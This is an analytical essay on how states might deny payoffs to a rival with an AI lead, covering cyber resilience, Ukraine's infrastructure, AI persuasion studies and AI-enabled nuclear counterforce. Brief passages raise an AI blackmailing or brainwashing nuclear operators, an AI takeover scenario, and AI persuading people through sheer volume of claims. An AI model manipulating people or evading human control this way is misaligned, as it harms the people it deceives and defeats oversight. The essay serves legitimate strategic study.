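The military version of the argument is the most familiar. *NATO and Societal Resilience*, from the European Centre of Excellence for Civilian Crisis Management, describes how a society that withstands attacks can keep supplying its armed forces, which then don't have to divert troops to civilian emergencies. An invader therefore meets a stronger army. This is deterrence by denial as Snyder understood it, and it depends on the army, because a country with ample supplies but no soldiers would be easy to occupy.

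Estonian writers have developed a version of total defence for attacks that involve no invasion. In 2007 Estonia suffered what they regard as the first cyberattack on a national scale, and it has faced sustained campaigns by a much larger adversary ever since. In *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI*, Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues (2026) draw on their experience of those campaigns as officials, bankers, engineers and academics. They argue that an attacker wants a parliamentary state to look broken to its own citizens and its government to look slow, and rarely wants to destroy the state. The damage helps the attacker only by eroding public trust, so a government that keeps that trust can deny the attacker its gain even when the damage is real.

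Raieste and colleagues recommend six steps, in order:

- **Choose what must not fail.** The government identifies a "Minimum Viable State", the few functions whose loss would endanger life, finance, public order or the working of the state. It then rehearses a fallback for each.
- **Protect the sources of digital trust.** It hardens the services on which other systems rely for trust until breaking them costs more than an attacker can afford.
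- **Raise the general standard.** Every regulated organisation meets a minimum level of security, and a regulator can suspend an unsafe service.
- **Defend at machine speed.** The law gives defenders authority in advance to act within hours, and others review their decisions afterwards.
- **Mobilise the population.** Professionals, reservists, students and ordinary citizens form one cyber workforce, on the model of Nordic total defence.
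- **Tell the truth first.** The government discloses incidents openly before the attacker can exploit them.

They expect some attackers to get in, and aim to stop incidents from becoming crises so that attackers lose more than they gain. In terms of the earlier worked example, most of the steps lower q, the chance that coercion works, and the hardening measures also raise K, the cost of attempting it.

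In its 2026 requirements, which Newsbomb's *Το ΝΑΤΟ ετοιμάζεται για πόλεμο* prints in Greek translation, NATO also claims that efforts by the whole government and society demonstrate the Alliance's determination and neutralise its adversaries' attempts at intimidation. A government that asks its citizens to store water and attend drills shows that it takes war seriously, in a way that is harder to fake than a speech. But people who have prepared carefully may still want to make concessions when the power goes out.

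The main objection is that resilience limits damage without deterring anyone. NATO has usually made only modest claims about resilience as a deterrent. An article that NATO (2019) published describes stronger civil preparedness as a complement to military modernisation and to the Alliance's overall deterrence and defence posture. Unlike soldiers and the threat of retaliation, a backup generator inflicts no losses on an attacker, and as Mueller's point about cheap attacks suggests, an attacker who loses nothing by failing can try again.

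Resilience could even make small attacks more attractive. Raieste and colleagues observe that attackers keep each move deniable enough that the victim responds alone, which is slower than an allied response. If the victim also repairs the damage within a day, its allies have even less reason to get involved, and the attacker may conclude that it can continue indefinitely. Consistent with this, nearly two decades of improving defences have not ended the campaigns against Estonia. Those defences may have discouraged worse attacks, but nobody outside the attacker's government would know.

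### Ukraine under attack

Ukraine provides far better evidence of what resilience achieves once deterrence has failed. The Atlantic Council's *Civilian infrastructure is now a strategic target* records repeated Russian strikes on power stations, substations, distribution networks, railways, ports and communications.

Ukraine's power grid survived the first weeks of the invasion partly through luck and speed. Ukraine had disconnected from the Russian grid for a test hours before the invasion and never reconnected. About three weeks later it joined the grid of continental Europe, which allowed it to import electricity. On 23 November 2022 Russian missiles disconnected every nuclear power station under Ukrainian control from the grid, and engineers reconnected them within about two days.

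Recovery became harder as the damage accumulated. According to the International Energy Agency (IEA), Russian strikes intensified in January 2026, during one of the harshest winters in recent years. Electricity demand reached 18 gigawatts mid-month, and parts of the country, including Kyiv, lost power for 17 hours or more a day. The IEA calls the result a catastrophic humanitarian and energy crisis and notes that Ukraine improvised many of its protective measures. Engineers can repair a substation many times, but each repair takes equipment and workers, and a determined attacker can strike again.

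Ukraine's communications and government networks have likewise withstood some attacks and failed under others. On the morning of the invasion, hackers disabled thousands of modems on a satellite network that Ukraine's forces used. Ukraine soon turned to Starlink, the American company SpaceX's satellite service. Shortly before the invasion, its parliament had allowed the government to store data in commercial clouds, and officials moved important records to servers abroad, out of reach of missiles. In April 2022 defenders removed malicious software designed to cut off electricity before it could cause an outage. In December 2023 a cyberattack took down Kyivstar, the largest mobile operator, which had about 24 million subscribers. Calls began to return within a day or so, and the company restored all its services in just over a week. A year later, the justice ministry's registers took weeks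 to restore after an attack.

These recoveries denied Russia much of the payoff from its strikes. By early 2026, after four winters of attacks on the grid, Ukraine still had a working government and an army in the field. In September 2026 Ukrainian officials briefed NATO on how they had kept critical services running. Air defences also helped by shooting down many of the missiles, and foreign governments sent transformers and money. A smaller country without such support might have repaired its grid just as skilfully and still run out of parts.

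Russia invaded anyway. This is weaker evidence against the theory than it first appears, because the theory concerns defences that an attacker can see and believe in, and much of Ukraine's resilience did not exist before the war. Russia also wanted territory and control of the government in Kyiv, and in February 2022 its planners seem to have expected to win before the state of the power grid mattered.

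The strikes after the first winter are a better test. By then Russia had seen Ukraine restore its electricity many times, yet it kept attacking the grid and eventually attacked harder. Russia already bore the main burdens of the war, so each further strike added relatively little to them. The strikes also forced Ukraine to choose between protecting its cities and its troops. Resilience reduced what each strike achieved but did not make the strikes pointless, because an attacker needs much less success to wear its opponent down than to break it.

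NATO expects that energy would probably be one of the main targets in any attack on its members, according to Euromaidan Press' *NATO 2025 Annual Report warns energy infrastructure is primary target*.

### Why deterrence is hard to see

Deterrence visibly failed in Ukraine, but its successes are harder to identify, because a state that never considered attacking looks the same as one that considered it and decided against it. Nobody has invaded Finland since the Second World War. Its shelters and grain reserves may have contributed, but so may its large army, its careful policy towards Moscow during the Cold War, and its NATO membership since 2023. Sweden remained at peace both when its total defence was strong and after it had cut it back, but it made the cuts because the threat seemed to have gone, so the peace that followed does not show that total defence made no difference.

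Even a large deterrent effect would be hard to detect, because invasions are rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that an unprepared country has a 10 per cent chance of being attacked in a decade and that resilience halves this to 5 per cent. The chance that ten prepared countries would all avoid attack for a decade would be about 60 per cent, compared with about 35 per cent for ten unprepared countries. A peaceful decade for all ten would be about 1.7 times as likely if preparation works as if it does nothing, so someone who began with even odds that it works would be only about 63 per cent sure after seeing one. Real countries also differ in their neighbours, wealth and alliances, and the ones that feel most threatened prepare most, which can make resilience look as though it attracts attacks.

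Smaller attacks happen more often, so there is more data on them. If hackers switched from well-defended countries to poorly defended ones, that would suggest that defences influence their choices. It would also mean that some of the benefit came from diverting attacks to other countries. Otherwise the best evidence would be records of hostile governments' discussions, which historians usually get decades later, if at all.

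### What carries over to AI

Defence against a state with an AI lead faces much the same problem of private ownership as total defence, because the networks such a state might attack belong largely to banks, hospitals, telecoms companies and cloud providers. NATO (2026) guidance suggests that member governments can involve these owners by signing dormant contracts that take effect in an emergency, protecting firms from liability when they report disruptions, sharing war-risk insurance, and including companies in exercises. The guidance creates no new legal obligations. Finland goes further by requiring firms to hold stocks and keeping them in permanent working groups.

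A defending state may also need help from AI companies, many of which will be based in other countries. Ukraine's use of Starlink is an encouraging precedent because a foreign company quickly supplied what the state lacked, but it also left part of Ukraine's communications dependent on one firm's decisions. A state that relies on the leading state's AI models to protect its networks is in an even weaker position, because the leading state could withdraw them to put pressure on it.

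Total defence takes a long time to build. Finland's supply system is about eighty years old and its shelters have accumulated since the 1950s, while NATO's members have given themselves until 2035 to reach their spending targets. Defenders in cyberspace have much less time, and it is shrinking. Raieste and colleagues cite figures showing that attackers took about two months on average to exploit a newly disclosed software flaw in 2018 and 2019, and five days in 2023. A government that starts preparing when a rival's AI lead becomes obvious will probably have time to change its laws, contracts and emergency plans, but not to rebuild its power grid.

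Preparation also needs public consent. Finland's long border with Russia helps explain why Finns accept a fee on their electricity, conscription, and the cost of shelters in their buildings. Even so, some owners neglect their shelters. Voters elsewhere may resist paying for protection against a danger with no obvious source, especially if it makes digital services less convenient. The Swedish brochure offers a partial answer, since most of its advice is as useful in a storm as in a war.

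The Nordic model fits the threat itself less well. Finland and Sweden have prepared mainly against one neighbour, whose forces they have studied for generations, whereas an AI lead might belong to a distant power or to a friendly one whose government later changes. The weapons are even harder to predict. Engineers can design a shelter for blast and fallout because they know the effects of both, but nobody can yet list everything that a much more capable AI might help to invent. The parts of total defence that transfer best are therefore the general ones, such as repair crews, spare parts, manual fallbacks, and a short list of functions that must not fail.

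Territory also matters less. An invader has to cross a border and hold land among people who may resist, so a prepared population makes the occupation harder every day. A state with an AI lead might not want land. It could demand a trade concession or a change of policy, and might need only one successful threat to get it.

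## Which payoffs defence can deny

The Nordic countries prepared for an invader whose aims and methods they knew fairly well. A state with an AI lead could use it in at least seven ways, and some are much easier to defend against than others. Five questions help to sort them:

- **Can the defending state act alone?** A government can order its own water utilities to keep manual pumps, but a country that imports its chips needs foreign suppliers to cooperate.
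- **Does the defence cost less than the added offence it cancels?** If it doesn't, the leading state can simply buy more. If the leader can spend three times as much on drones as the defender can spend on stopping them, the defender has to stop each drone for a third of its price. A lead that makes the leader richer lowers that figure every year.
- **Can it be in place in time?** The defence has to work before the leader can use its advantage, which may be soon after the advantage becomes visible.
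- **Does it work against methods that nobody has foreseen?** A vaccine protects against particular germs, while an air filter removes almost anything that floats.
- **Does it depend on the leader's own technology?** If so, the leader can withdraw it or tamper with it.

The answers below are rough judgements, and most would change with the size of the lead. No defence can remove the leader's growth, so the last row covers a follower that manages its own AI accidents better.

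| Payoff | Can the defender act alone? | Cheaper than the offence? | In place in time? | Works against unforeseen methods? | Depends on the leader's technology? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disarming nuclear strike | Yes, if it has nuclear weapons | Probably, as hiding some warheads is easier than finding all of them | Mostly, with existing forces | Fairly well, if the forces are varied | Hardly |
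| Cyberattack | Partly, as private firms own many networks | Unclear | Repairs yes, replacing old systems no | Partly, through isolation and manual fallbacks | Often |
| Engineered pathogens | Mostly, though outbreaks cross borders | Unclear | Stockpiles yes, clean air in most buildings no | Filters well, vaccines poorly | Little |
| Economic coercion | Rarely | No, if it means duplicating whole industries | Stockpiles yes, chip factories no | Partly | Heavily |
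| Conventional superiority | Nuclear powers yes, most others need allies | Often, when holding ground | Drones yes, submarines no | Partly | Perhaps for chips |
| Mass persuasion | Mostly | Unclear | For officials yes, for everyone no | Partly | Yes, if citizens rely on the leader's chatbots |
| Faster growth | Yes | Only if accidents are expensive | Probably | Fairly well | Usually |

Defence works best when the leader has to complete a difficult physical task, such as finding every missile launcher, and the defender can make that task harder on its own territory. It works worst when the leader only has to withhold something the defender needs.

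### Conventional superiority

A state with conventional superiority can win battles without nuclear weapons. A state with an AI lead could gain this superiority by combining data from satellites, radar and aircraft to find hidden forces and strike them before they move. It could also use drones that fly and fight without pilots, so the number of trained people no longer limits the size of an attack.

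Decoys and camouflage make targeting harder. Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that no computer may be able to combine sensor data well enough to find all of a country's nuclear weapons. Decoys and camouflage protect conventional forces less, because an attacker can win without destroying all of them. If it destroys 80 of 100 conventional missile launchers, the remaining 20 may not be enough for the defender to win the war, whereas 20 surviving nuclear missiles could destroy the attacker's cities.

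Drones can help the weaker side too. In Ukraine, cheap drones have destroyed tanks that cost many times as much, which suits an army that only has to stop an advance. The advantage shrinks if the leader can build drones in the quantities Aschenbrenner predicts. Fearon doubts this would happen quickly, because a country would still have to manufacture even a brilliantly designed drone swarm, and its armed forces would have to learn to use it.

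The delay helps only a defender that can move faster than its rival. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from the American nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, compares the pace of research with the pace of military procurement. Materials scientists had been finding about 2,500 new stable inorganic compounds a year when an AI system found nearly 400,000. By contrast, work on the first submarine of America's new Columbia class began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the class should serve until late in the century. Generous, Cook and Pruet knew of no AI breakthrough that had undermined American military superiority by late 2025, but a defender would still be wise to put more of its money into equipment it can replace every year or two.

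Conventional inferiority matters less for countries with secure nuclear forces. Fearon compares a war between non-nuclear powers to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can win the auction even if its army is weaker. North Korea has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make an invasion very unlikely, and it has kept building them despite American superiority. On this view, even enormous growth from AI would not let a country safely conquer a nuclear-armed rival. But the leading state could still take things that its rival doesn't value enough to risk nuclear war, and most countries have no nuclear weapons.

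A weapon that appears without warning would be harder to prepare for. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, warned a US Senate subcommittee that human-level AI might suddenly give one country a decisive "wonder weapon". His example is a "splendid first cyber strike", in which software finds and exploits so many flaws in an enemy's networks that the enemy can't strike back in cyberspace. Wonder weapons are the first of the five problems he identified with his RAND colleague Joel Predd.

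But in Mitre's example, the victim loses only its means of cyber retaliation. It could still use missiles, ships or sanctions if these didn't depend on the same networks. Generous and colleagues recommend preparing a wide variety of ways to hit back, including designs the United States developed but never deployed, though they accept that this could start an arms race. Their proposal is deterrence by punishment, but variety also helps defence, because one unexpected discovery is less likely to defeat everything at once. Fearon thinks wonder weapons are too unlikely to justify intensive arms racing or pre-emptive attacks.

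### Mass persuasion

A leading state might not need threats if it could change the minds of another country's voters and officials. Fearon ranks such subversion among the most serious security dangers of advanced AI, along with the spread of weapons of mass destruction to small groups.

The strongest evidence on AI's persuasive skill comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Oxford University and the UK AI Security Institute. In four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. They were not told whether the persuader was a person or an AI model such as Claude Opus 4.6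 or GPT-5.4. A control group chatted about a non-political topic.

The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of major international competitions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Some later returned for coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place.

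| Human persuaders | Number | Change in opinion (points, compared with the control group) | AI's advantage over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It sent replies of 294 words on average in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters, and it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from 37. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

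In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

These effects had mostly faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. The AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the humans had a detectable effect on donations by then. A government that wanted to influence a foreign public would therefore probably have to keep reaching the same people, or reach them just before a vote. The participants were paid volunteers, and few people would otherwise spend 14 minutes discussing policy with a stranger online.

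An AI lead may add little to a state's power to persuade. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) describes an earlier experiment with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, in which fine-tuning could make very small, widely available models as persuasive as massive proprietary ones. The leading state's bigger advantage may be that foreigners already use its chatbots. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies could influence public debate by choosing which positions their models will argue for.

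*My response to AI 2027* (2025), by Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, replies to a widely read scenario in which a superhuman AI takes over the world. Buterin wants people to have AI models that run on their own devices, work only for them and warn them about manipulation. Taiwan's Message Checker app, which scans for suspicious links and rumours on the user's phone, is an early example. An AI trying to persuade someone would then face a person whose own AI might be only slightly less capable. Buterin also wants a less centralised information system, so that no one can dominate it. He admits that getting everyone to use such models quickly would be very hard, and that adoption would start with politicians, civil servants and key programmers.

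The experiments give some support to this idea. Participants' suspicions that a persuader had lied were almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false, so an automatic fact-checker would tell them something they usually miss. But accurate claims were about as persuasive as false ones, and a persuader could mislead someone by selecting true facts, so the analyser would also need to supply the missing arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test such a tool. Their findings also suggest a simpler measure: online platforms could limit how much an account can write and how quickly. A slowed AI would still be as persuasive as a coached champion, though, and it could talk to thousands of people at once.

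Protecting officials first makes sense if they will make the important decisions within a few years, but elected officials also have to listen to voters, whom the same campaign may have persuaded.

### Faster growth

A defending state can't affect its rival's growth, but it can try to keep more of its own gains from AI. Jackson bases his case for this on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which says that failures are inevitable in complex systems whose parts affect one another quickly. He expects AI agents to make such failures more common, and argues that a country keeps the benefit of AI minus the losses from AI accidents, added up over many years.

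In his illustration, one country wins the race to advanced AI and another gets it later. The runner-up receives the same benefits but has 5 per cent lower accident costs. Suppose that the benefits are worth 100 a year to either country, that accidents cost the winner *c* a year, and that the runner-up starts *T* years later. After *t* years the winner has gained (100 − *c*) × *t* and the runner-up (100 − 0.95*c*) × (*t* − *T*). The runner-up catches up when

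*t* = *T* × (100 − 0.95*c*) / 0.05*c*

With a five-year head start for the winner, the results are:

| Winner's accident costs per year (*c*) | Winner's net gain per year | Runner-up's net gain per year | Years until the runner-up catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 90.5 | 905 |
| 50 | 50 | 52.5 | 105 |
| 80 | 20 | 24 | 30 |
| 95 | 5 | 9.75 | About 10 |
| 102 | −2 | 3.1 | Already ahead |

Jackson's claim that a small advantage in resilience can decide the contest therefore holds only if accidents consume nearly all the benefits of AI. In the last row, the runner-up is ahead even before it adopts AI, because the winner is losing money. If the winner's costs rose above about 105, the runner-up would lose money too.

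Jackson describes the costs of AI incidents so far as relatively modest. For comparison, he cites estimates that a faulty 2024 software update from the security company CrowdStrike cost about $13 billion worldwide, which is little next to the gains that enthusiasts expect from AI. If accidents stay that cheap, a runner-up would need a much larger advantage than 5 per cent.

The result also depends on benefits staying constant. Suppose instead that both benefits and costs grow by 20 per cent a year from the date each country adopts AI. The winner, five years ahead, would then always have benefits about 2.5 times as large as the runner-up's. Even with accident costs at 95 per cent of benefits, the runner-up would never catch up, though at 10 per cent growth it eventually would. A leader whose AI speeds up further AI research would presumably be closer to the 20 per cent case.

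Jackson mentions two further complications. The winner's accidents may harm other countries before they have any benefits of their own. If the runner-up loses 5 a year to these accidents during its five-year wait, it would need about 15 years to catch up in the 95 case instead of 10. But the winner may still be paying for the race, while a country that never joined has no such debt and can learn from the winner's mistakes.

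Jackson's precautions include limits on how many orders an AI agent can place in an hour, and ways to run infrastructure manually if AI fails. These are worth having even if they don't change who comes out ahead, because they would limit losses if AI turns out to be much more accident-prone than it has been so far.

### Routes nobody foresaw

Mueller warns that an attacker can pick whichever weak points are left. This applies to all of these defences, and a far more capable attacker may also find weak points that nobody knew about. Generous and colleagues explain why AI makes such discoveries more likely. They estimate that six experts might spend a million dollars developing one long-shot idea for breaking a code, while AI agents could generate and test a thousand new methods in a few minutes for a few hundred dollars. Most would fail, but where it is easy to check whether a method works,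 the attacker needs only one success, while the defender may need a decade to modify a warhead.

One reply is that most routes to serious harm pass through a few physical or institutional chokepoints. An airborne germ has to reach someone's lungs, whoever designed it. A hacker who wants to wreck a turbine has to make it spin too fast, and a mechanical governor can prevent that however the hacker got in. A government can require two people to confirm each order in person, however many forged ones it receives.

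Some invented numbers illustrate the value of a chokepoint. If an attacker has 50 independent routes, each with a 5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 92 per cent. If every route must also pass a barrier that fails one time in ten, independently on each attempt, the attacker's overall chance falls to 22 per cent. If instead the barrier has a 10 per cent chance of containing a flaw that makes it fail every time, and otherwise always holds, the attacker's chance is about 9 per cent.

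The reply is weakest where people control the chokepoint. Fearon suggests disconnecting nuclear command systems from outside networks, then imagines an AI that gets around this by brainwashing or blackmailing the operators. He is "not sure what could be done in that case". Chokepoints also attract attacks, and some routes bypass them, such as a germ spread through food when the defence is air filters. Unknown attack routes can't be counted, so the claim that most of them pass through a few chokepoints is a judgement about physics and institutions.

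Buterin argues that defence is unrealistic if one side gets so far ahead that nobody else comes close to keeping up. His defences assume that the attacker can't hack every country's systems at once, doesn't control local security forces, and hasn't persuaded people that defence is unnecessary. He thinks that, if these conditions hold, even a high chance of partial failure would deter an AI that already had a powerful position to lose. The same reasoning applies to a leading state that would have to attack openly, but much less to one that could keep trying in secret.

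A defender can itself search for undefended routes. Generous and colleagues propose a large government computing facility where AI agents would try to find new threats before rivals do. They argue that without something comparable, it will be impossible to know what a rival's agents might discover. The United States or China could build one, but a smaller state would probably need to share an ally's.

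## Nuclear retaliation against a state with an AI lead

The ability to carry out a disarming nuclear strike is the most important payoff to deny, because it determines how far a leading state could press its other advantages. Fearon's comparison of a nuclear crisis to an auction implies that a state that can retaliate limits what a stronger rival can take from it. Without the risk of retaliation, the leading state could back any demand with a nuclear threat.

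The ceiling depends on a second-strike capability, meaning nuclear forces that could survive an attack and retaliate. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, argue in an interview with 80,000 Hours that AI probably won't remove that capability. They cite Russia as well as North Korea, Fearon's example. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet Russia doesn't give way on the matters it cares about most.

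The most detailed opposing case is Govind Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, in which he argues that a large AI lead could make a disarming strike affordable by the mid-2030s. Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, published a shorter version in AI Frontiers in June 2026.

The leading state could destroy the weapons before launch, cut them off from their commanders, or shoot down the missiles that survive, but it would need to combine these methods. Suppose, hypothetically, that a country has 100 submarines, launchers and silos, and that an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The attacker would have only a 37 per cent chance of destroying all 100. If it could also intercept everything fired by up to three survivors, its chance of escaping retaliation would rise to 98 per cent. However, Winter-Levy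 notes that one submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so three survivors could fire far too many to intercept.

### Finding submarines

Seawater blocks radar almost completely, so navies mostly listen for submarines. Only low-frequency sound travels far, and the ocean distorts it and adds noise. Nuclear submarines are so hard to detect that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could help navies find them by combining faint signals from sonar, from instruments that detect the magnetic disturbance of a steel hull, and from satellite radar that picks up a submarine's wake.

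Physics limits the range at which magnetic detectors can find submarines. The signal weakens with the cube of the distance, so a detector must be eight times as sensitive to work from twice as far away. Pimpale cites a Chinese superconducting detector from 2017 with a range of 6 kilometres, compared with a few hundred metres for ordinary ones. It would still cover only about 110 square kilometres at a time, so an attacker would need nearly 700,000 of them to watch 30 million square miles of ocean. Such detectors are more useful for following a submarine whose rough position is already known.

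Satellites can search much larger areas, but their radar works best on submarines that are moving fast or near the surface. Laser sensors can find slow submarines down to about 200 metres, but not through cloud. A submarine can therefore make itself harder to detect by going deeper and slower. Its owner can also jam sensors, play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers, or keep more boats at sea.

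Cote (2019) warns against generalising, because a submarine's chances of avoiding detection depend on who owns it and who is looking for it. American submarines patrol the deep ocean, where an attacker has to search a much larger area. Russia and China keep theirs in "bastions", defended waters near their own coasts. An attacker knows roughly where to look, and the water is often shallow, but Clark and Walton describe networks of sensors, aircraft, ships and mines that could keep American submarines from tracking Russian ones there.

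Specialists mostly expect submarines to stay hidden. Sanchez examined quantum sensors, AI, satellites and advanced acoustics in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, and found that only AI processing of passive sonar offered a real, though incremental, improvement. Stefanick (2025) points out in *Undersea nuclear forces* that the technologies that threaten submarines can also protect them. Pimpale accepts that such forecasts may be right when both sides progress together, but he worries that an AI lead could give one side many years of progress that the other lacks.

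### Finding mobile launchers

China and Russia also carry nuclear missiles on large trucks, which can hide in tunnels or under bridges and move at night or under cloud. AI is well suited to finding them because satellites and aircraft already collect more data than human analysts can study, and pictures of such trucks in public parades can be used to train the software.

But the attacker has to hit the truck where it is when the warhead arrives. If ten minutes pass between the last sighting and the impact, a truck that can drive anywhere at 60 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within about 310 square kilometres. At 90 kilometres an hour, the area more than doubles. Roads would narrow the search, and continuous tracking would narrow it further. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, doubts that an attacker could track every launcher across a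 large country, pass the positions to its weapons and strike in time while the defender was trying to hide the launchers.

The countermeasures can be simple. The defender can hang netting over roads, build decoys or make its trucks faster, and in a crisis it could attack the satellites. None of this requires AI as good as the attacker's, but the trucks do have to leave their garrisons, where Russia and China normally keep them in peacetime.

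### Cutting off the order to retaliate

The attacker might disable the networks that detect an attack and carry launch orders, rather than target the weapons themselves. In the United States these networks include more than 150 systems, such as satellites, radars and command posts. Some countries have command bunkers 700 metres underground, and better targeting wouldn't help against these because even a direct nuclear hit might not reach them.

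Software is the more plausible weak point. Pimpale thinks leaders would need at least 15 minutes to assess a warning and order retaliation, while missiles fired on a low path from a nearby submarine could arrive in about ten. A cyberattack that delayed the warning by even a few minutes would help the attacker destroy missiles in their silos. It would help less against submarines already at sea, which could retaliate later.

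The attacker can't test its software on the real network, because the victim might mistake the test for the start of a war. Keeping long-term access to the network also risks discovery. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, add that nuclear weapons use old, simple technology and aren't networked, so an AI could not hack them directly, although it might attack the systems that transmit launch orders.

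Defenders can run backup networks on different frequencies and software, and prepare for the possibility that no order arrives. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built the Perimeter system, or Dead Hand, for the same purpose. Pimpale concludes that it only passed launch authority to people in a bunker, although popular accounts describe it as automatic. Goldstein and Salib expect frightened states to go further by letting more people order a launch or by building systems that fire unless someone regularly sends a coded signal to stop them. They consider both extraordinarily dangerous because either could start a war by accident.

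### Stopping the missiles that survive

A national missile defence has less than 30 minutes to find and hit warheads travelling at up to 20 times the speed of sound. Pimpale counts only 44 American interceptors of this kind, each with about a 55 per cent chance of a hit. If the United States fired four at each warhead, it could engage only 11 warheads, so a single surviving submarine could overwhelm the defence. Even against 11, the chance of stopping them all would be roughly 63 per cent, assuming independent shots and no decoys.

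The usual objection to larger missile defences is cost. In an example from Pimpale's AI Frontiers article, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the retaliating state can always add missiles for less than the leading state spends on interceptors. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000, the leading state would gain the cost advantage.

Decoys could restore the defender's advantage. If each missile released five convincing decoys with its warhead, and the leading state fired four interceptors at each object, it would spend $2.4 million per missile even at the lower price. Better AI might tell decoys from warheads, but it would need reliable data on both, which the defender has good reason to hide or falsify. Interceptors in orbit might hit a missile before it released its warhead and decoys, but only those passing overhead at the time would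 be close enough. Pimpale's plan includes about 100,000 orbital interceptors.

The defender can also build more warheads or use weapons that bypass the shield. Russia is developing an underwater nuclear drone, Poseidon, and Winter-Levy mentions the possibility of smuggling small nuclear devices into enemy territory. Even a perfect missile shield would therefore not guarantee safety.

### Pimpale's route to a disarming strike

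In Pimpale's scenario, set between 2032 and 2038, either the United States or China has a large lead in AI. He assumes AI that does most programming and routine office work, but not superintelligence. The leader attacks without warning in peacetime, when bombers are on their airfields, mobile launchers are in their garrisons and most submarines are in port. The attacker therefore has to find only a few submarines at sea. It hits known targets within minutes and relies on missile defence to stop any missiles the surviving forces launch. Pimpale estimates that a state could prepare such an attack within two to five years of gaining a sufficient lead.

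He also expects more accurate missiles to make leaders less reluctant. With smaller warheads, an attack might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions. That could weaken the nuclear taboo, the moral revulsion that has helped prevent the use of nuclear weapons.

The weakest part of the argument is its estimate that costs will fall tenfold. In the AI Frontiers article, Pimpale supports it with the financial accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development takes 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, administration and sales about 21 per cent, and production 31 to 51 per cent. If AI eliminated the first two categories, total costs would fall only two- or threefold. A tenfold saving would also require production costs to fall by about 70 to 80 per cent.

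Some savings are possible. Devices that satellites use to measure their orientation can sell for over $100,000, although their parts cost perhaps a few thousand. Pimpale expects larger savings on military equipment, which involves more paperwork and security checks. But even if costs fell by two-thirds, the interceptor in his example would still cost over $3 million, and the defender could still outbuild it.

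The plan also depends on surprise and very large construction projects. Pimpale suggests disguising some of the work, for example by adding radar to a new generation of Starlink communications satellites. But he admits that laser satellites for finding submarines would reveal the purpose, and he regards the months of coordination before the strike as the plan's greatest uncertainty. If a single leak led the defender to disperse its launchers and submarines, the attacker would face a much harder problem than it had prepared for.

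### Which side has more time

Winter-Levy says the outcome depends on how fast AI progress turns into a military advantage and how fast the threatened state adapts. In this table, the times for satellites and submarines are Pimpale's estimates, and most of the others are rough judgements.

| Leading state's step | Time | Countermeasure | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar satellites to find launchers | At least 1–2 years | Dispersal, netting, decoys | Days to disperse, perhaps a year or two for the rest |
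| Sensors to track nearly all submarines | 2–4 years | More patrols with existing submarines | Weeks or months, if crews are ready |
| The same sensors | 2–4 years | A new class of quieter submarines | At least 5–7 years |
| Thousands of cheap interceptors | Up to 5 years | More warheads and decoys | Some every year |
| Software to disrupt launch orders | Perhaps months, in secret | Backup networks, standing orders | Months or years, so best done beforehand |

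The defender loses the race if it waits for new submarines. It does much better with measures that use its existing forces, and it can also expand those forces while the leading state prepares. According to US estimates that Pimpale cites, China went from a little over 200 warheads in 2020 to about 600 in 2025. At that pace it would add 160 to 400 during Pimpale's two to five years. Pimpale replies that the leader's stronger AI would let it answer each countermeasure faster than the defender could invent the next. This is plausible for software but less convincing for satellites and interceptors, which the leader still has to build and launch.

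The greatest danger comes from advances that rivals cannot see. Winter-Levy notes that AI might suddenly extract more from intelligence that a state already collects, without any new satellites to warn its rivals. Something similar happened during the Cold War, when the Soviet Union was vulnerable for more than a decade without fully knowing it. CSBA's *Is America's Dominance Below the Seas Coming to an End?* describes how American forces trailed Soviet submarines from the early 1960s to the late 1970s. The American advantage began to shrink in the mid-1970s, after the Soviet Union learned from a spy ring that its submarines were noisy and obtained quieting technology.

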